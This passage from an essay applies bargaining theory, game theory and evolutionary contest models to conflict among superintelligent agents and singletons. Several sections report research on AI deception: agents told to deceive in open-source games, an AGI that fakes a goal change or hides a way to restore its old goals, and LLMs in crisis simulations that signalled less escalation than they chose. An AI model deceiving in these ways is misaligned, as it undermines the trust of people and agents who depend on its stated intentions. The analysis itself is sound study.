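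Under Nash's rule, the best division is 64 for A and 36 for B. The merged agent will choose this division if it gives A's goal a weight of 4/7 and B's a weight of 3/7, because with that division, one more unit of energy adds the same weighted utility whichever goal receives it.

A's larger weight comes entirely from its better prospects in a fight. If B built up its forces until each agent could expect 25 units from fighting, Nash's rule would give them equal weights and 50 units each. B therefore has a reason to arm before it negotiates, and so does A. Agents that expect to merge peacefully could start an arms race, although agreeing to merge early would save some of the resources they would otherwise spend on arming.

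If each agent valued every additional unit of energy as much as the one before, a merged agent maximizing a weighted sum of their goals would spend all 100 units on the goal with the larger weight, however small the difference. If B's goal had the smaller weight, B would do better to fight, so the contract would have to fix the shares directly.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that fixed weights are right only if both parties start with the same beliefs. Otherwise, the weights should shift towards the party whose beliefs better predicted the merged agent's observations. Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that a comet will return, B thinks there is a 20% chance, and they merge with equal weights. If the comet returns, the merged agent should multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to the return. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights become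 4/5 and 1/5, and the agent will spend about 94 units on A's goal and 6 on B's. If the comet doesn't return, the split will be reversed.

Both would sign this contract, because each expects to win the bet. By its own beliefs, each has an expected utility of about 8.2, compared with 7.1 from a fixed equal split. But one of them will lose almost everything, and if it still exists as a separate agent with its own forces, it may want to leave. A complete merger avoids this because no separate loser remains.

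Millidge compares the weights to equity in a company, where some members hold more than others. He expects a growing merged mind to attract new members only if its values include enough of what they want. He also thinks mergers may be temporary, as with slime moulds, whose cells gather to reproduce and then disperse.

### Why empires stop growing

Each of these routes leads to a single order that must then hold together. Conquered land provides resources for troops, who can then take more land, so Millidge asks why the ancient Egyptians did not end up ruling the world. His answer is that a pharaoh had to delegate. A general sent to conquer a province might decide to become pharaoh himself, and officials sent to collect taxes might keep them. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. It gets worse as an empire grows, because news from a distant province passes through many people and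 arrives late.

An artificial agent could send a copy of itself where a human ruler would send a general. Millidge argues that a copy with exactly the same mind, in constant contact with the original, would remove the difficulties that have kept empires small. Minds might then become much larger, as organisms did when single cells joined to form animals.

Whether an agent can rely on copies of itself to be loyal depends on what it wants. If it wants a certain computation finished, its copies will want that too. But if it wants to be in charge, each copy will want to be in charge instead. Even loyal copies that have seen different things may reach different conclusions and work against each other until they can share what they know.

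### How far one mind can reach

The speed of light limits how often they can compare notes. The last column of the table shows how long the wait would seem to a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human:

| Distance | Time for a signal to cross | As experienced by the faster mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Through the Earth** | 0.04 seconds | 12 hours |
| **Across a sphere around the Sun, as wide as the Earth's orbit** | 17 minutes | 32 years |
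| **To the nearest star beyond the Sun** | 4.2 years | 4.2 million years |
| **Across the Milky Way** | about 100,000 years | about 100 billion years |

Millidge estimates that a mind the size of the Earth would take seconds to form a thought, but light crosses the planet more than 20 times in one second, so such a mind could easily keep up with humans. A mind spread around the Sun could have only a few thoughts an hour if each thought involved the whole mind. A mind spread across several stars could not sustain a single train of thought, so any unity would have to come from goals or rules that its distant parts already share.

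A singleton only has to prevent challenges to its rule, which is much less demanding than maintaining a single train of thought. But distance makes even this hard. Suppose a colony at the nearest star rebels. The solar system's government will hear of it 4.2 years later, and a fleet sent at once at 99% of the speed of light will take another 4.3 years to arrive. If the rebels' industry doubles every year, it will by then be about 360 times larger than when the rebellion began.

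The government could station loyal forces in the colony from the start, but those forces would need to be trustworthy with nobody nearby to watch them. Wendt finds the same regress in Thomas Hobbes's argument for the state, because the soldiers who protect everyone else are armed and no higher power protects them from each other.

The first launches to other stars may matter most. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that less than a minute of the Sun's output could accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light. A command to turn back, sent a year after such a probe had left, would take 99 years to reach it, and a second probe travelling at the same speed would never catch up. Any arrangement meant to cover other star systems must therefore be in place before the first probes leave.

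### Drift and rebellion

Even a loyal colony can change. Suppose settlers cross the galaxy in 10,000 hops of ten light-years each, and each colony has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to pass on the original goal. Only about one line of settlement in 22,000 would arrive with the goal intact. If the chance of failure were one in a million, about 99% would arrive with it intact.

Checking copies bit by bit could reduce copying errors to that level or below. The harder problem is that a mind also changes as it learns after being copied. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a regime that keeps a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI and continually replaces its workforce with fresh copies. This would stop drift, but it would also lose what the old workforce had learned, unless the regime could separate knowledge from values.

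Millidge expects an agent to send out successors only as far as it can keep them aligned with itself. An agent would gain nothing by sending a probe to the far side of the universe if it expected the probe to develop other goals. But if even one agent did not care what its descendants wanted, its lineage could take the places the others had left empty, and distant rivals would appear without anyone having planned them.

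Rebellion can also start at the centre. Millidge calls it "mind cancer" when one part of a merged mind starts to reproduce for itself, much as a tumour escapes the body's controls. Bostrom thinks a singleton might still remain stable forever if surveillance and control over minds could stop every internal challenge, but he lists cryptography among the technologies that could work against centralised control.

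Wendt relies less on force. He accepts that a world state could break up for a time, since people's demands change and coercion has not always kept states together. But he expects the pressures that created it to bring it back. Competition would then return from time to time but not last, as long as the fragments still faced the same pressures and remained close enough to reunite. Colonies thousands of light-years apart would have little reason to reunite.

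### Rivals from elsewhere

Wendt sets aside the possibility of an extraterrestrial rival, but a singleton able to travel between galaxies might have to consider it. In 2021 Hanson and three co-authors published a model of "grabby" aliens, civilisations that expand fast, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there. The model tries to explain why humans seem to have appeared early. Advanced life should be much more common later in the history of the universe, because it needs time to pass through several unlikely steps and many stars will last far longer than the Sun. The model's explanation is that new civilisations can arise only until grabby ones have taken the space.

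Hanson and his co-authors estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the volume of the universe and that humanity's descendants could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now. Nobody sees them yet because they expand so fast that their light arrives only shortly before they do.

Carlsmith doubts this reasoning, which he finds very elaborate. He prefers a simpler explanation for why we see no aliens, which is that life is extremely rare and the universe is extremely large. He would not be surprised if there were nobody else within reach. Hanson's model depends on treating the date when humans appeared as evidence about aliens, and anyone who rejects that step has little reason to accept the model's estimates. But Carlsmith's view is also a guess, as he acknowledges.

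The disagreement affects whether a singleton could safely relax. When a listener asked what would happen if a civilisation that had restrained its growth met aliens that had not, Carlsmith conceded that the civilisation would lose or get caught in a wasteful arms race. A singleton that took this possibility seriously might drive its own members as hard as any competitor would have. The danger would be smaller if defence is easier than attack in space, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think it may be.

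Distance eventually removes this threat. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so a signal that leaves the Milky Way today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16 billion light-years away. Two civilisations expanding towards each other could still meet if they started less than about twice that far apart. Civilisations that started farther apart could never trade, fight or learn of each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humanity could reach about 10 billion galaxies.

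The same expansion would break up any singleton that spread so widely. In roughly 150 billion years, only the small group of galaxies that gravity keeps near the Milky Way will still be reachable from it. Colonies in other groups will be permanently cut off. If their values have drifted by then, that will no longer lead to competition, because they will have nothing left to compete for.

### What ending competition would cost

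Any order that lasted so long could also preserve its mistakes. A bad singleton would face none of the pressures that a badly run state faces today. When a state adopts a ruinous economic system, Bostrom notes, other states may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and foreign ideas and examples may encourage reform.

Suppose every independent society has a one-in-ten chance of adopting ruinous institutions. The expected loss is the same for ten societies as for a singleton, since on average one of the ten will be ruined, and a singleton has a one-in-ten chance of losing everything. The singleton is worse because nobody would be left to rescue or replace it, whereas nine healthy societies could help the tenth. But ten societies can also destroy one another in a war, which a singleton can prevent.

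Carlsmith warns that people who favour more control from above tend to picture the version they prefer and then get another. He lists totalitarian rule, stagnation, incompetence and uniformity among the likely results, along with the exclusion of newcomers, as practised by guilds and monopolies. An authority would have to act against new competitors while they were still weak to stop them from becoming dangerous. Carlsmith compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Carlsmith would still accept these risks to restrain agents that want power for its own sake.

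Foresight Institute would rather keep many powers that hold each other in check. Its model is the United States Constitution, whose designers cared more about avoiding tyranny than about achieving the best possible government, and accepted slower decisions to do so. Keeping many powers protects against errors that only a rival can correct. But it works only while no member can overpower the others combined. A member that grew as fast as the leader in MacAskill and Moorhouse's accelerating model could become that strong before the others had agreed on a response.

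A singleton could also have a very limited role. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that guarantees security, does little else, and is almost undetectable in daily life. He adds that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies within it. These societies could experiment, attract each other's citizens and copy what worked, which would preserve some of the correction that competition had provided. But they could not correct the enforcer itself unless its founders had given them a way to replace it. Agents could then compete for the top position again, though perhaps through elections instead of war.

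## Why would agents that can foresee the cost of a fight still fight?

Agents that neither merge nor accept a common authority have to settle their disputes themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, A and B both armed because each chose alone and neither could bind the other. If they can talk first and propose any division of the star, it is harder to explain why they would ever fight, because both know in advance that fighting destroys part of what they want.

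The political scientist Fearon posed this puzzle about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He set aside irrational leaders and leaders who profit from wars while others suffer the losses. He argued that an explanation has to show what stops the two sides from finding or keeping a deal that both prefer to war. It is not enough to show that a state can gain more from a war than it loses, because both sides would do better still if they agreed on the same outcome without fighting. The lack of a higher authority to prevent war is not a sufficient explanation either.

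### The deal that beats fighting

Suppose the star yields 100 units of energy, A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and each side would use up 15 units fighting. On average, A would end up with 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 units and B with 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25. Together they would have 70, because the fight would use up the other 30. Any split that gives A between 45 and 75 units is therefore better for both than fighting.

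If A wins with probability *p*, and fighting costs A and B the fractions *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ of the prize, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *c*ₐ and *p* + *c*ᵦ to fighting. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive fight leaves more deals that both agents prefer to it.

Fearon's proof assumes that the prize is divisible and that neither side likes to gamble. The second assumption matters less than it seems, because agents that like to gamble could roll dice for the star without damaging it. But agents that enjoy fighting for its own sake, like those Hutter imagined, are an exception.

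### Hidden strength

A deal can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.9 and B puts A's chance at 0.5. A expects 75 units from fighting and B expects 35. Together they want at least 110 units, so no split of 100 satisfies both.

When A and B disagree about their chances of winning a fight, at least one of them is wrong, and both could gain by comparing what they know. But each also gains by seeming stronger than it is. If B loses nothing by exaggerating, a weak B will make the same claims as a strong B, and A will learn nothing from them. In July 1914, as Fearon recounts, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect.

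Actions can be more convincing than words, but only if a weaker or less determined side would not take them. Mobilising an army meets this test because it creates a real risk of war. So an agent may have to risk the fight it wants to avoid in order to show that it would fight.

An agent can also lose an advantage by revealing it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians by explaining its plans, because that would have made the plans less likely to work.

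Uncertainty about what a fight would cost the other side can lead to one, even if both agents agree on who would probably win. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units. A knows that it would win a fight with probability 0.6 and that fighting would cost it 15 units, but not whether fighting would cost B 5 units or 25. B will accept a demand of up to 65 units if its cost is 5, and up to 85 if its cost is 25. If A thinks the higher cost has a probability of 0.6, demanding 85 brings A 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 45 = 69 units on average, while demanding 65 brings a certain 65. A therefore does best by demanding 85, even though it expects a fight with probability 0.4.

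A later article, *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that conditions like these are necessary for war but not sufficient. Whether a particular dispute ends in war depends on what the parties don't know, so anyone trying to explain a single war has to treat its outbreak as a matter of chance.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Agents that agree on every fact can still fight if power is about to shift. Suppose A and a rival both want a star that yields 100 units in each of two periods. A would win a fight with probability 0.6 now but only 0.1 later, and whoever wins a fight now takes the yield of both periods. If fighting uses up 15 units of A's resources, fighting now brings A 0.6 × 200 − 15 = 105 units on average.

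B can offer A the whole first period's yield to keep the peace. But in the second period, A would expect to lose by fighting (0.1 × 100 − 15 = −5), so B can keep everything. A therefore gets at most 100 from peace, which is less than it expects from attacking now, so it attacks.

| | A, whose power is falling | B, whose power is rising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fight now** | 105 | 65 | 170 |
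| **Peace without binding promises** | at most 100 | at least 100 | 200 |
| **Peace if B could bind itself to share** | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Both would prefer the last row to a fight, but B cannot secure it by promising to give A 20 units later, because B will then do better to keep them. This commitment problem would arise whatever B's character. A fears the terms it will have to accept once B is strong, even if it does not expect B to attack.

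The size of the shift matters. If A's later chance of winning were 0.25, A could count on 10 units in the second period, and a total of 110 would be enough to keep the peace. Fearon notes that a rising state can also make itself safer by giving up some of its new strength. European powers used to do something similar when they let rivals make matching gains in territory.

Rapid progress in AI could produce very large shifts in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state builds a superintelligence. It claims that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war, because the other states might have nothing left to bargain with once one state has a superintelligence.

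Gaining the prize can also shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use the advantage to demand more. Energy and matter can shift power in this way almost everywhere, since agents can turn them into weapons or into equipment for collecting more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* counts races to grab resources in space among the major challenges that advanced AI could bring. Conceding the first few asteroids in such a race could be dangerous even if they were worth little in themselves.

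### Prizes that nobody can split

Some prizes, such as a throne or the top position in a singleton, seem impossible to divide. Fearon accepts that such prizes could in principle cause a war but doubts that they often do. The winner can pay the loser or give way on another issue, or the two can take turns. They can also draw lots, as Mafia families have done for construction contracts.

Suppose A and B draw lots for an indivisible star worth 100 units, with a 60% chance for A. The draw is worth 60 units on average to A and 40 to B, while fighting is worth 45 and 25. But if B loses the draw, it gets nothing, and fighting would still bring it 25 on average. The lottery therefore prevents a fight only if the loser is bound by the result. The political scientist Powell (2006) concluded that indivisible prizes are a commitment problem rather than a separate cause of war.

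### What greater intelligence would remove

Superintelligence would remove some of the disagreements that lead to war. Analysts with the same evidence can disagree because war is too complicated for them to work out, and Fearon suspects that this may matter more than secrets about military strength. Leaders who reasoned well would sometimes become less confident of winning when an opponent refused to back down, but Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any crisis. Superintelligent agents should easily infer from such a refusal that their chances may be worse than they thought.

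Superintelligent agents would still have secrets, though they might find ways to reveal only as much as a deal required. A and B could jointly build a machine that examined the weapons of both and reported only the probability that A would win. Each would have to trust that the machine had examined all the weapons and would leak nothing beyond that probability.

Intelligence alone helps even less with commitment problems. In the two-period example, A attacks because both agents correctly predict B's behaviour. But software agents might be able to bind themselves in a way that states can't.

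### Programs that read each other

Two programs can each read the other's source code before acting. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz used this idea to define program equilibrium. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes it as a Nash equilibrium in which players choose programs instead of actions.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two unarmed agents got 50 units each, two armed agents got 30 each, and an agent that armed alone got 70 while the other got 10. Suppose A and B each submit this program: "If the other program is an exact copy of this one, only collect energy. Otherwise, arm." Both collect, and each gets 50. If A submits any other program, B's program arms, and A gets at most 30. Neither can gain by switching programs, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the agents meet only once.

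This program is fragile because it arms if the other program's code has one extra space. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied programs that look for proofs instead of matching text. Their simplest example cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two such programs can cooperate even if different people wrote them differently.

The two programs can cooperate even though it looks circular for each to wait for a proof about the other. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both programs cooperate. If there is a proof of it, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can verify this reasoning, so it can prove that both cooperate. If the programs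 search for long enough, they find this proof and cooperate.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models can read strategic code. They took 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked each model whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and replaced the programs' descriptive names, and 84% after they scrambled every name in the code. This shows good comprehension, but the accuracy is far too low to rely on in a disarmament treaty. The test also covered only ten rounds, so it would count a program that defects in round eleven as cooperative.

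Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs that played against each other. Each match had ten stages, and an agent could read its opponent's program from the previous stage before rewriting its own. They told some agents to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not do substantially better than their opponents. This result covers only one model writing short programs. An earlier study that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite found that agents trained by reinforcement learning did not settle into cooperation even when they were transparent to each other.

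### Replacing the fight

If A and B cannot agree on a division, they might still agree on a less harmful way to disagree. The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed this idea for agents that act through delegates and call such a change a safe Pareto improvement.

Suppose agents A and B each have a delegate that can insist or yield. If both delegates yield, each side gets 50 units. If only one insists, its side gets 70 and the other gets 30. If both insist, they fight, which leaves each side with 10 on average. A and B don't know how often their delegates will fight.

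The sides now agree to replace the fight with a simulated battle for the star. It destroys nothing, so each side will get 50 on average. They also make the delegates value this battle at only 10, the same as the real fight, so the delegates choose as they would have before. If the delegates would have avoided a fight, nothing changes, and if they would have fought, each side is better off by 40. The improvement is "safe" because it doesn't depend on guessing how the delegates will behave.

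But each side has a reason to cheat. If A secretly makes its delegate value the simulated battle at 50, insisting becomes that delegate's best choice whatever B's delegate does. B's delegate still values the battle at 10, so if it expects A's delegate to insist, it will yield and accept 30. A safe Pareto improvement therefore needs a reliable way to check what the other side's program will do, just as a program equilibrium does.

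### Disguised goals

An agent that publishes its code proves little unless that code controls its weapons. B would have to inspect A's hardware and make sure that A had no other forces elsewhere. Even the right code may be impossible to interpret, because no general method can determine how every possible program will behave. But agents that wanted to reassure each other could write programs that were easy to check. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner contrast short programs of this kind with neural network weights, which people cannot simply read.

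An agent could also try to become trustworthy by changing what it wants. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an artificial agent that promises to reward a person called Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, the agent gains nothing by rewarding her, and Alice can foresee this. If the agent first changes its goals so that it dislikes breaking its word, Alice will cooperate, which makes the change worthwhile by the agent's old goals.

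This works only if others can see at least part of the agent's goals. An agent that can fake a change to more trustworthy goals gets the benefit while keeping its old ones, so others have reason to doubt every such change. Miller and his co-authors add that the ability to change goals weakens reputation. A long record of honesty is weaker evidence of future honesty if the agent could have changed its goals recently.

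Their opening story shows how hard it would be to settle the doubt. An agent that at first wants only paperclips changes its goals to reassure its programmers. Later it worries that its former self may have hidden a mechanism to restore the old goals and planted false memories to conceal it. It uses considerable computing power to search itself. If an agent with full access to its own code cannot be sure, a rival that sees only part of the code will have even more trouble.

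### Racing to commit first

Even perfectly reliable commitments would not guarantee peace, because an agent can also commit to an unfair demand. In the prisoner's dilemma with visible code, A might submit a program that arms 40% of the time and collects the rest of the time, as long as B's program always collects. If B's program does anything else, A's always arms. If B accepts, it gets 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 50 = 34 units on average, and A gets 58. B does best to accept, because if it refuses it can get at most 30, by arming too.

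B could make the same demand of A, and whichever agent commits first gets the larger share. If both commit before seeing the other's choice, their demands are incompatible, so both arm and each gets 30. The philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo called this the commitment races problem in 2019. The agents have a reason to commit before they have thought carefully, and he warned that the results could be disastrous.

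Intelligence can even be a handicap. An agent that predicts others well will work out that its rival has already committed, and its best response is then to give in. A rival that cannot or will not make such predictions won't give in for that reason. A clever agent might therefore avoid learning about its rivals, or decide in advance to ignore unfair commitments. But deciding in advance is itself a commitment, so this may only make the agents race to commit earlier.

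Commitments also make extortion more effective. Suppose B threatens to wreck collectors worth 30 units to A unless A hands over 20. Once A has refused, B would lose 5 units by attacking and gain nothing, so A can ignore the threat. But if B has bound itself to attack after a refusal, A does better to hand over the 20 units than to lose 30.

Miller and his colleagues suggest that an agent could defend itself by adopting an enormous dislike of giving in to blackmail and letting potential blackmailers see this. B would then gain nothing by threatening A. But if B had already committed itself to carrying out its threat, or did not believe that A had changed, it would attack, and A would lose 30 units while B lost 5. A also needs to tell extortion apart from hard bargaining, because an agent that refused every deal proposed by someone able to hurt it would turn down many good ones.

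### Attack and defence

Binding promises matter more when attacking is easier than defending. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight face to face, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly does not help them, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate later.

Suppose A would win with probability 0.8 if it struck first and 0.4 if B did. With the same cost of 15 units each, A expects 65 units from attacking first and B expects 45, so no split of 100 can give both enough to hold back. If the advantage of striking first were smaller, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, they would need only 55 and 35 to hold back, and a narrow range of peaceful splits would remain. In general, no split can prevent a fight when the difference between A's two chances of winning is larger than the combined cost of fighting as a share of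 the prize.

A weapon that favours attack need not have this effect. If it makes total victory and total defeat more likely but does not favour whoever strikes first, war becomes riskier for both sides, and cautious agents may find more deals acceptable. Fearon also doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes war on its own, because the European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thinks this advantage mainly makes other problems worse by leaving fewer acceptable deals.

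In space, destroying a target could be easy. A one-kilogram probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light carries as much energy as about 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. If an attacker launched it from the nearest star beyond the Sun, the light from the launch would arrive only about two weeks before the probe.

Hitting a target that can move is harder. At launch, the attacker sees where the target was 4.2 years earlier, and the probe needs another 4.2 years to arrive. A habitat that had changed its speed by just one metre per second at the start of that 8.4-year period would be about 270,000 kilometres from its expected position, so the probe would have to steer on the way. Capturing the target intact is harder still, since an invading force has to slow down and then face defenders who can use the energy of their whole star.

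These facts don't settle whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. A star would survive a bombardment that destroyed everything around it, so a patient attacker could destroy the defenders first and send settlers later. The defenders could deter this by hiding weapons far from anything worth attacking. Striking first would then bring little benefit, but each side would have to accept hidden weapons that treaty inspectors couldn't count.

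### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in conflict. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

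At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Threats seldom worked, as opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 actions at the nuclear level. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

The models also gave misleading signals. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle and high levels it usually went further than it had announced. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with a deadline. In one of those wins, its opponent had come to expect restraint. This resembles Fearon's point about incentives to misrepresent strength and resolve, except that here an agent gained by appearing less willing to fight than it was.

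The rules explain part of the violence. Each turn, territory moved towards whichever side had chosen the more extreme action, in proportion to the gap between them, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession would lose ground unless its opponent conceded at least as much. The models could not sign an enforceable treaty or pay each other to stop, so the simulation left out most of the deals that make war puzzling in Fearon's theory. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars also happened because a random accident raised GPT-5.2's choice to the maximum. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so their effects are hard to separate.

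A much larger study, in which models only gave advice, found less willingness to use nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the wording and the country being advised, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose from five options, ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. They recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Even the model that recommended nuclear use most often did so in only 1.9% of answers.

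Many of these answers changed from run to run, although the researchers varied only the order of the options. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The result of a single game like Payne's may therefore depend as much on chance and the scenario as on the model's character.

Neither study can show how agents much more capable than these models would behave. The models learned from human writing, including decades of Cold War strategy, which Payne suggests is one reason they treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. A superintelligent agent might not treat them that way, and it might notice deals that these models missed. It might also be better at deception and at planning a successful first strike. A closer test of Fearon's puzzle would let the models inspect each other's code and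 sign binding agreements, and score each side on what it had left at the end.

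## When does natural selection produce contests without serious injury?

Animals often settle disputes with little bloodshed, even though they can't sign treaties or read each other's source code. In many snake species, males wrestle over mates without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but don't attack an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. The horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backwards that two males must kneel with their heads between their knees to fight.

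Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, set out to explain this "limited war". It needs explaining because the winner of a fight gains mates or territory, so selection might be expected to produce the deadliest possible weapons and tactics. Restraint is likely to last only if it benefits the individual that shows it. Biologists had usually explained restraint by saying that unlimited fighting would endanger the species, but a snake that bit while all the others wrestled would win its fights and leave more offspring long before its species was in danger.

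### Why all-out attack fails

Maynard Smith and Price looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, which is roughly one that no rare alternative can beat once most of the population uses it. They simulated contests in which two equally strong animals took turns choosing whether to fight conventionally, attack dangerously or retreat. Each dangerous attack had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. Winning scored 60 points, a serious injury scored −100, and retreating unharmed scored 0. Short contests earned a small bonus for the time and energy saved.

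They compared five strategies:

- **Mouse** fights conventionally and flees from any dangerous attack.
- **Hawk** always attacks dangerously.
- **Bully** attacks opponents that don't hit back and flees from those that keep doing so.
- **Retaliator** fights conventionally but answers a dangerous attack with another.
- **Prober-retaliator** does the same, but occasionally tries a dangerous attack and continues if the opponent doesn't hit back.

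The table gives the average points that each strategy earned against two kinds of opponent:

| Strategy | Against a hawk | Against a retaliator |
|---|---|---|
| **Mouse** | 19.5 | 29.0 |
| **Hawk** | −19.5 | −18.1 |
| **Bully** | 4.9 | 11.9 |
| **Retaliator** | −22.3 | 29.0 |
| **Prober-retaliator** | −20.1 | 26.9 |

In a population of hawks, a mouse does much better than a hawk because it leaves before it gets hurt, so the population won't remain all hawks. In a population of retaliators, a hawk does worse than anything else, and no strategy does better than retaliation. Mice do as well as retaliators there because nobody attacks them, so they can slowly become more common by chance. Once mice exceed about 7% of the population, occasional probing becomes advantageous and prober-retaliators take over from retaliators, but fighting stays limited.

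### The hawk–dove game

The later hawk–dove game reduces this to two strategies. Two hawks fight until one is injured. A dove retreats from a hawk, and two doves settle the matter peacefully, with each winning half the time. If the prize is worth *V* and an injury costs *C*, a hawk that meets another hawk has an even chance of gaining *V* or losing *C*, so it gets (*V* − *C*)/2 on average. With a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, the payoffs are:

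| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 |

These numbers measure the change in an animal's expected number of offspring. If a fraction *p* of the population plays hawk, a hawk gets −3*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 7*p* on average, and a dove gets 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 2*p*. The two are equal when *p* = 0.4. Hawks do better than doves and spread when they are rarer than that, but decline when they are more common because they meet each other too often. In general, the stable fraction is *V*/*C*, and everyone plays hawk when the prize adds at least as many expected offspring as an injury takes away.

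At the equilibrium of 40% hawks, the average payoff is 1.2. If every animal played dove, it would be 2. The difference comes from the 16% of contests in which two hawks meet and one gets hurt. But an all-dove population isn't stable, because the first hawk to appear would get 4. Selection therefore limits violence, but not to the level that would be best for the group. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, points out that whether such models predict restraint depends on what one expected, since they also predict much more fighting than would be good for the population.

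Even contests that injure nobody can be wasteful. Maynard Smith and Price also considered animals that have no dangerous weapons, so the one that persists longer wins. No fixed limit on persistence is stable, because a rival that persisted slightly longer would win. At the stable mixture of limits, an animal gains nothing on average by staying instead of giving up at once. For a prize worth 4, each contestant loses 2 on average by persisting, so their combined losses equal the value of the prize. This leaves them worse off than the hawk–dove equilibrium does, even though nobody is injured.

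### Roars and weights

Real rivals are seldom equally strong, and they can avoid a fight by finding out who would win. Red deer stags often stand apart and take turns roaring. According to *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function*, the roars carry information about each stag's chance of winning, and roaring contests settle about half of the disputes. Funnel-web spiders shake the web early in a fight, revealing who is heavier, and the lighter spider withdraws. Gluing a small lead weight to the loser's back can make it the winner.

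As in Fearon's account of war, a signal of strength is useful only if a weak rival can't easily fake it. Maynard Smith and Price apply this reasoning to rage. The best response to a hawk is to leave, so an animal could gain by looking uncontrollably furious. But if many animals bluffed like this, selection would favour those that stood their ground. A male elephant in musth, a periodic state of heightened aggression, secretes a dark fluid that runs down its face. Maynard Smith and Price suggest that this mark can't be faked, and other elephants keep away from males that have it.

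### Respect for owners

A convention can prevent fights even between equals. Suppose every animal plays hawk when it owns a territory and dove when it intrudes on someone else's. Owners keep their territory and intruders leave. If each animal is the owner half the time, its average payoff is 2, the same as in a population of doves. Unlike the dove population, this one is stable. An animal that always played hawk would average only 0.5, because it would gain 4 as an owner but lose an average of 3 as an intruder.

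Grafen argues that this convention fails when the prize is important enough. He gives three conditions: territories last a long time, only animals with territories reproduce, and vacant territories are rare. An intruder that respects ownership will then almost certainly die childless, so it has little to lose by fighting. Grafen calls this the desperado effect. Suppose a territory brings ten offspring over a lifetime. If an intruder has a 2% chance of ever finding a vacant one, waiting gives it an average of 0.2 offspring. Fighting gives it an average of one, even if it has only a 10% chance of winning and will die if it loses.

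A losing animal has more reason to avoid a dangerous fight if it can expect another chance. Young animals that always yield to older ones have a reason to stay alive, because their turn will come, but the smallest adults have no such reason if small adults always yield to large ones. Speckled wood butterflies seem to respect ownership of sunlit patches on the forest floor. A patch may disappear within two hours and new ones keep forming, so the loser can soon find another. Grafen concludes that animals will use ownership to settle minor disputes but fight seriously over long-term territories, even at the risk of death.

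### One prize or many

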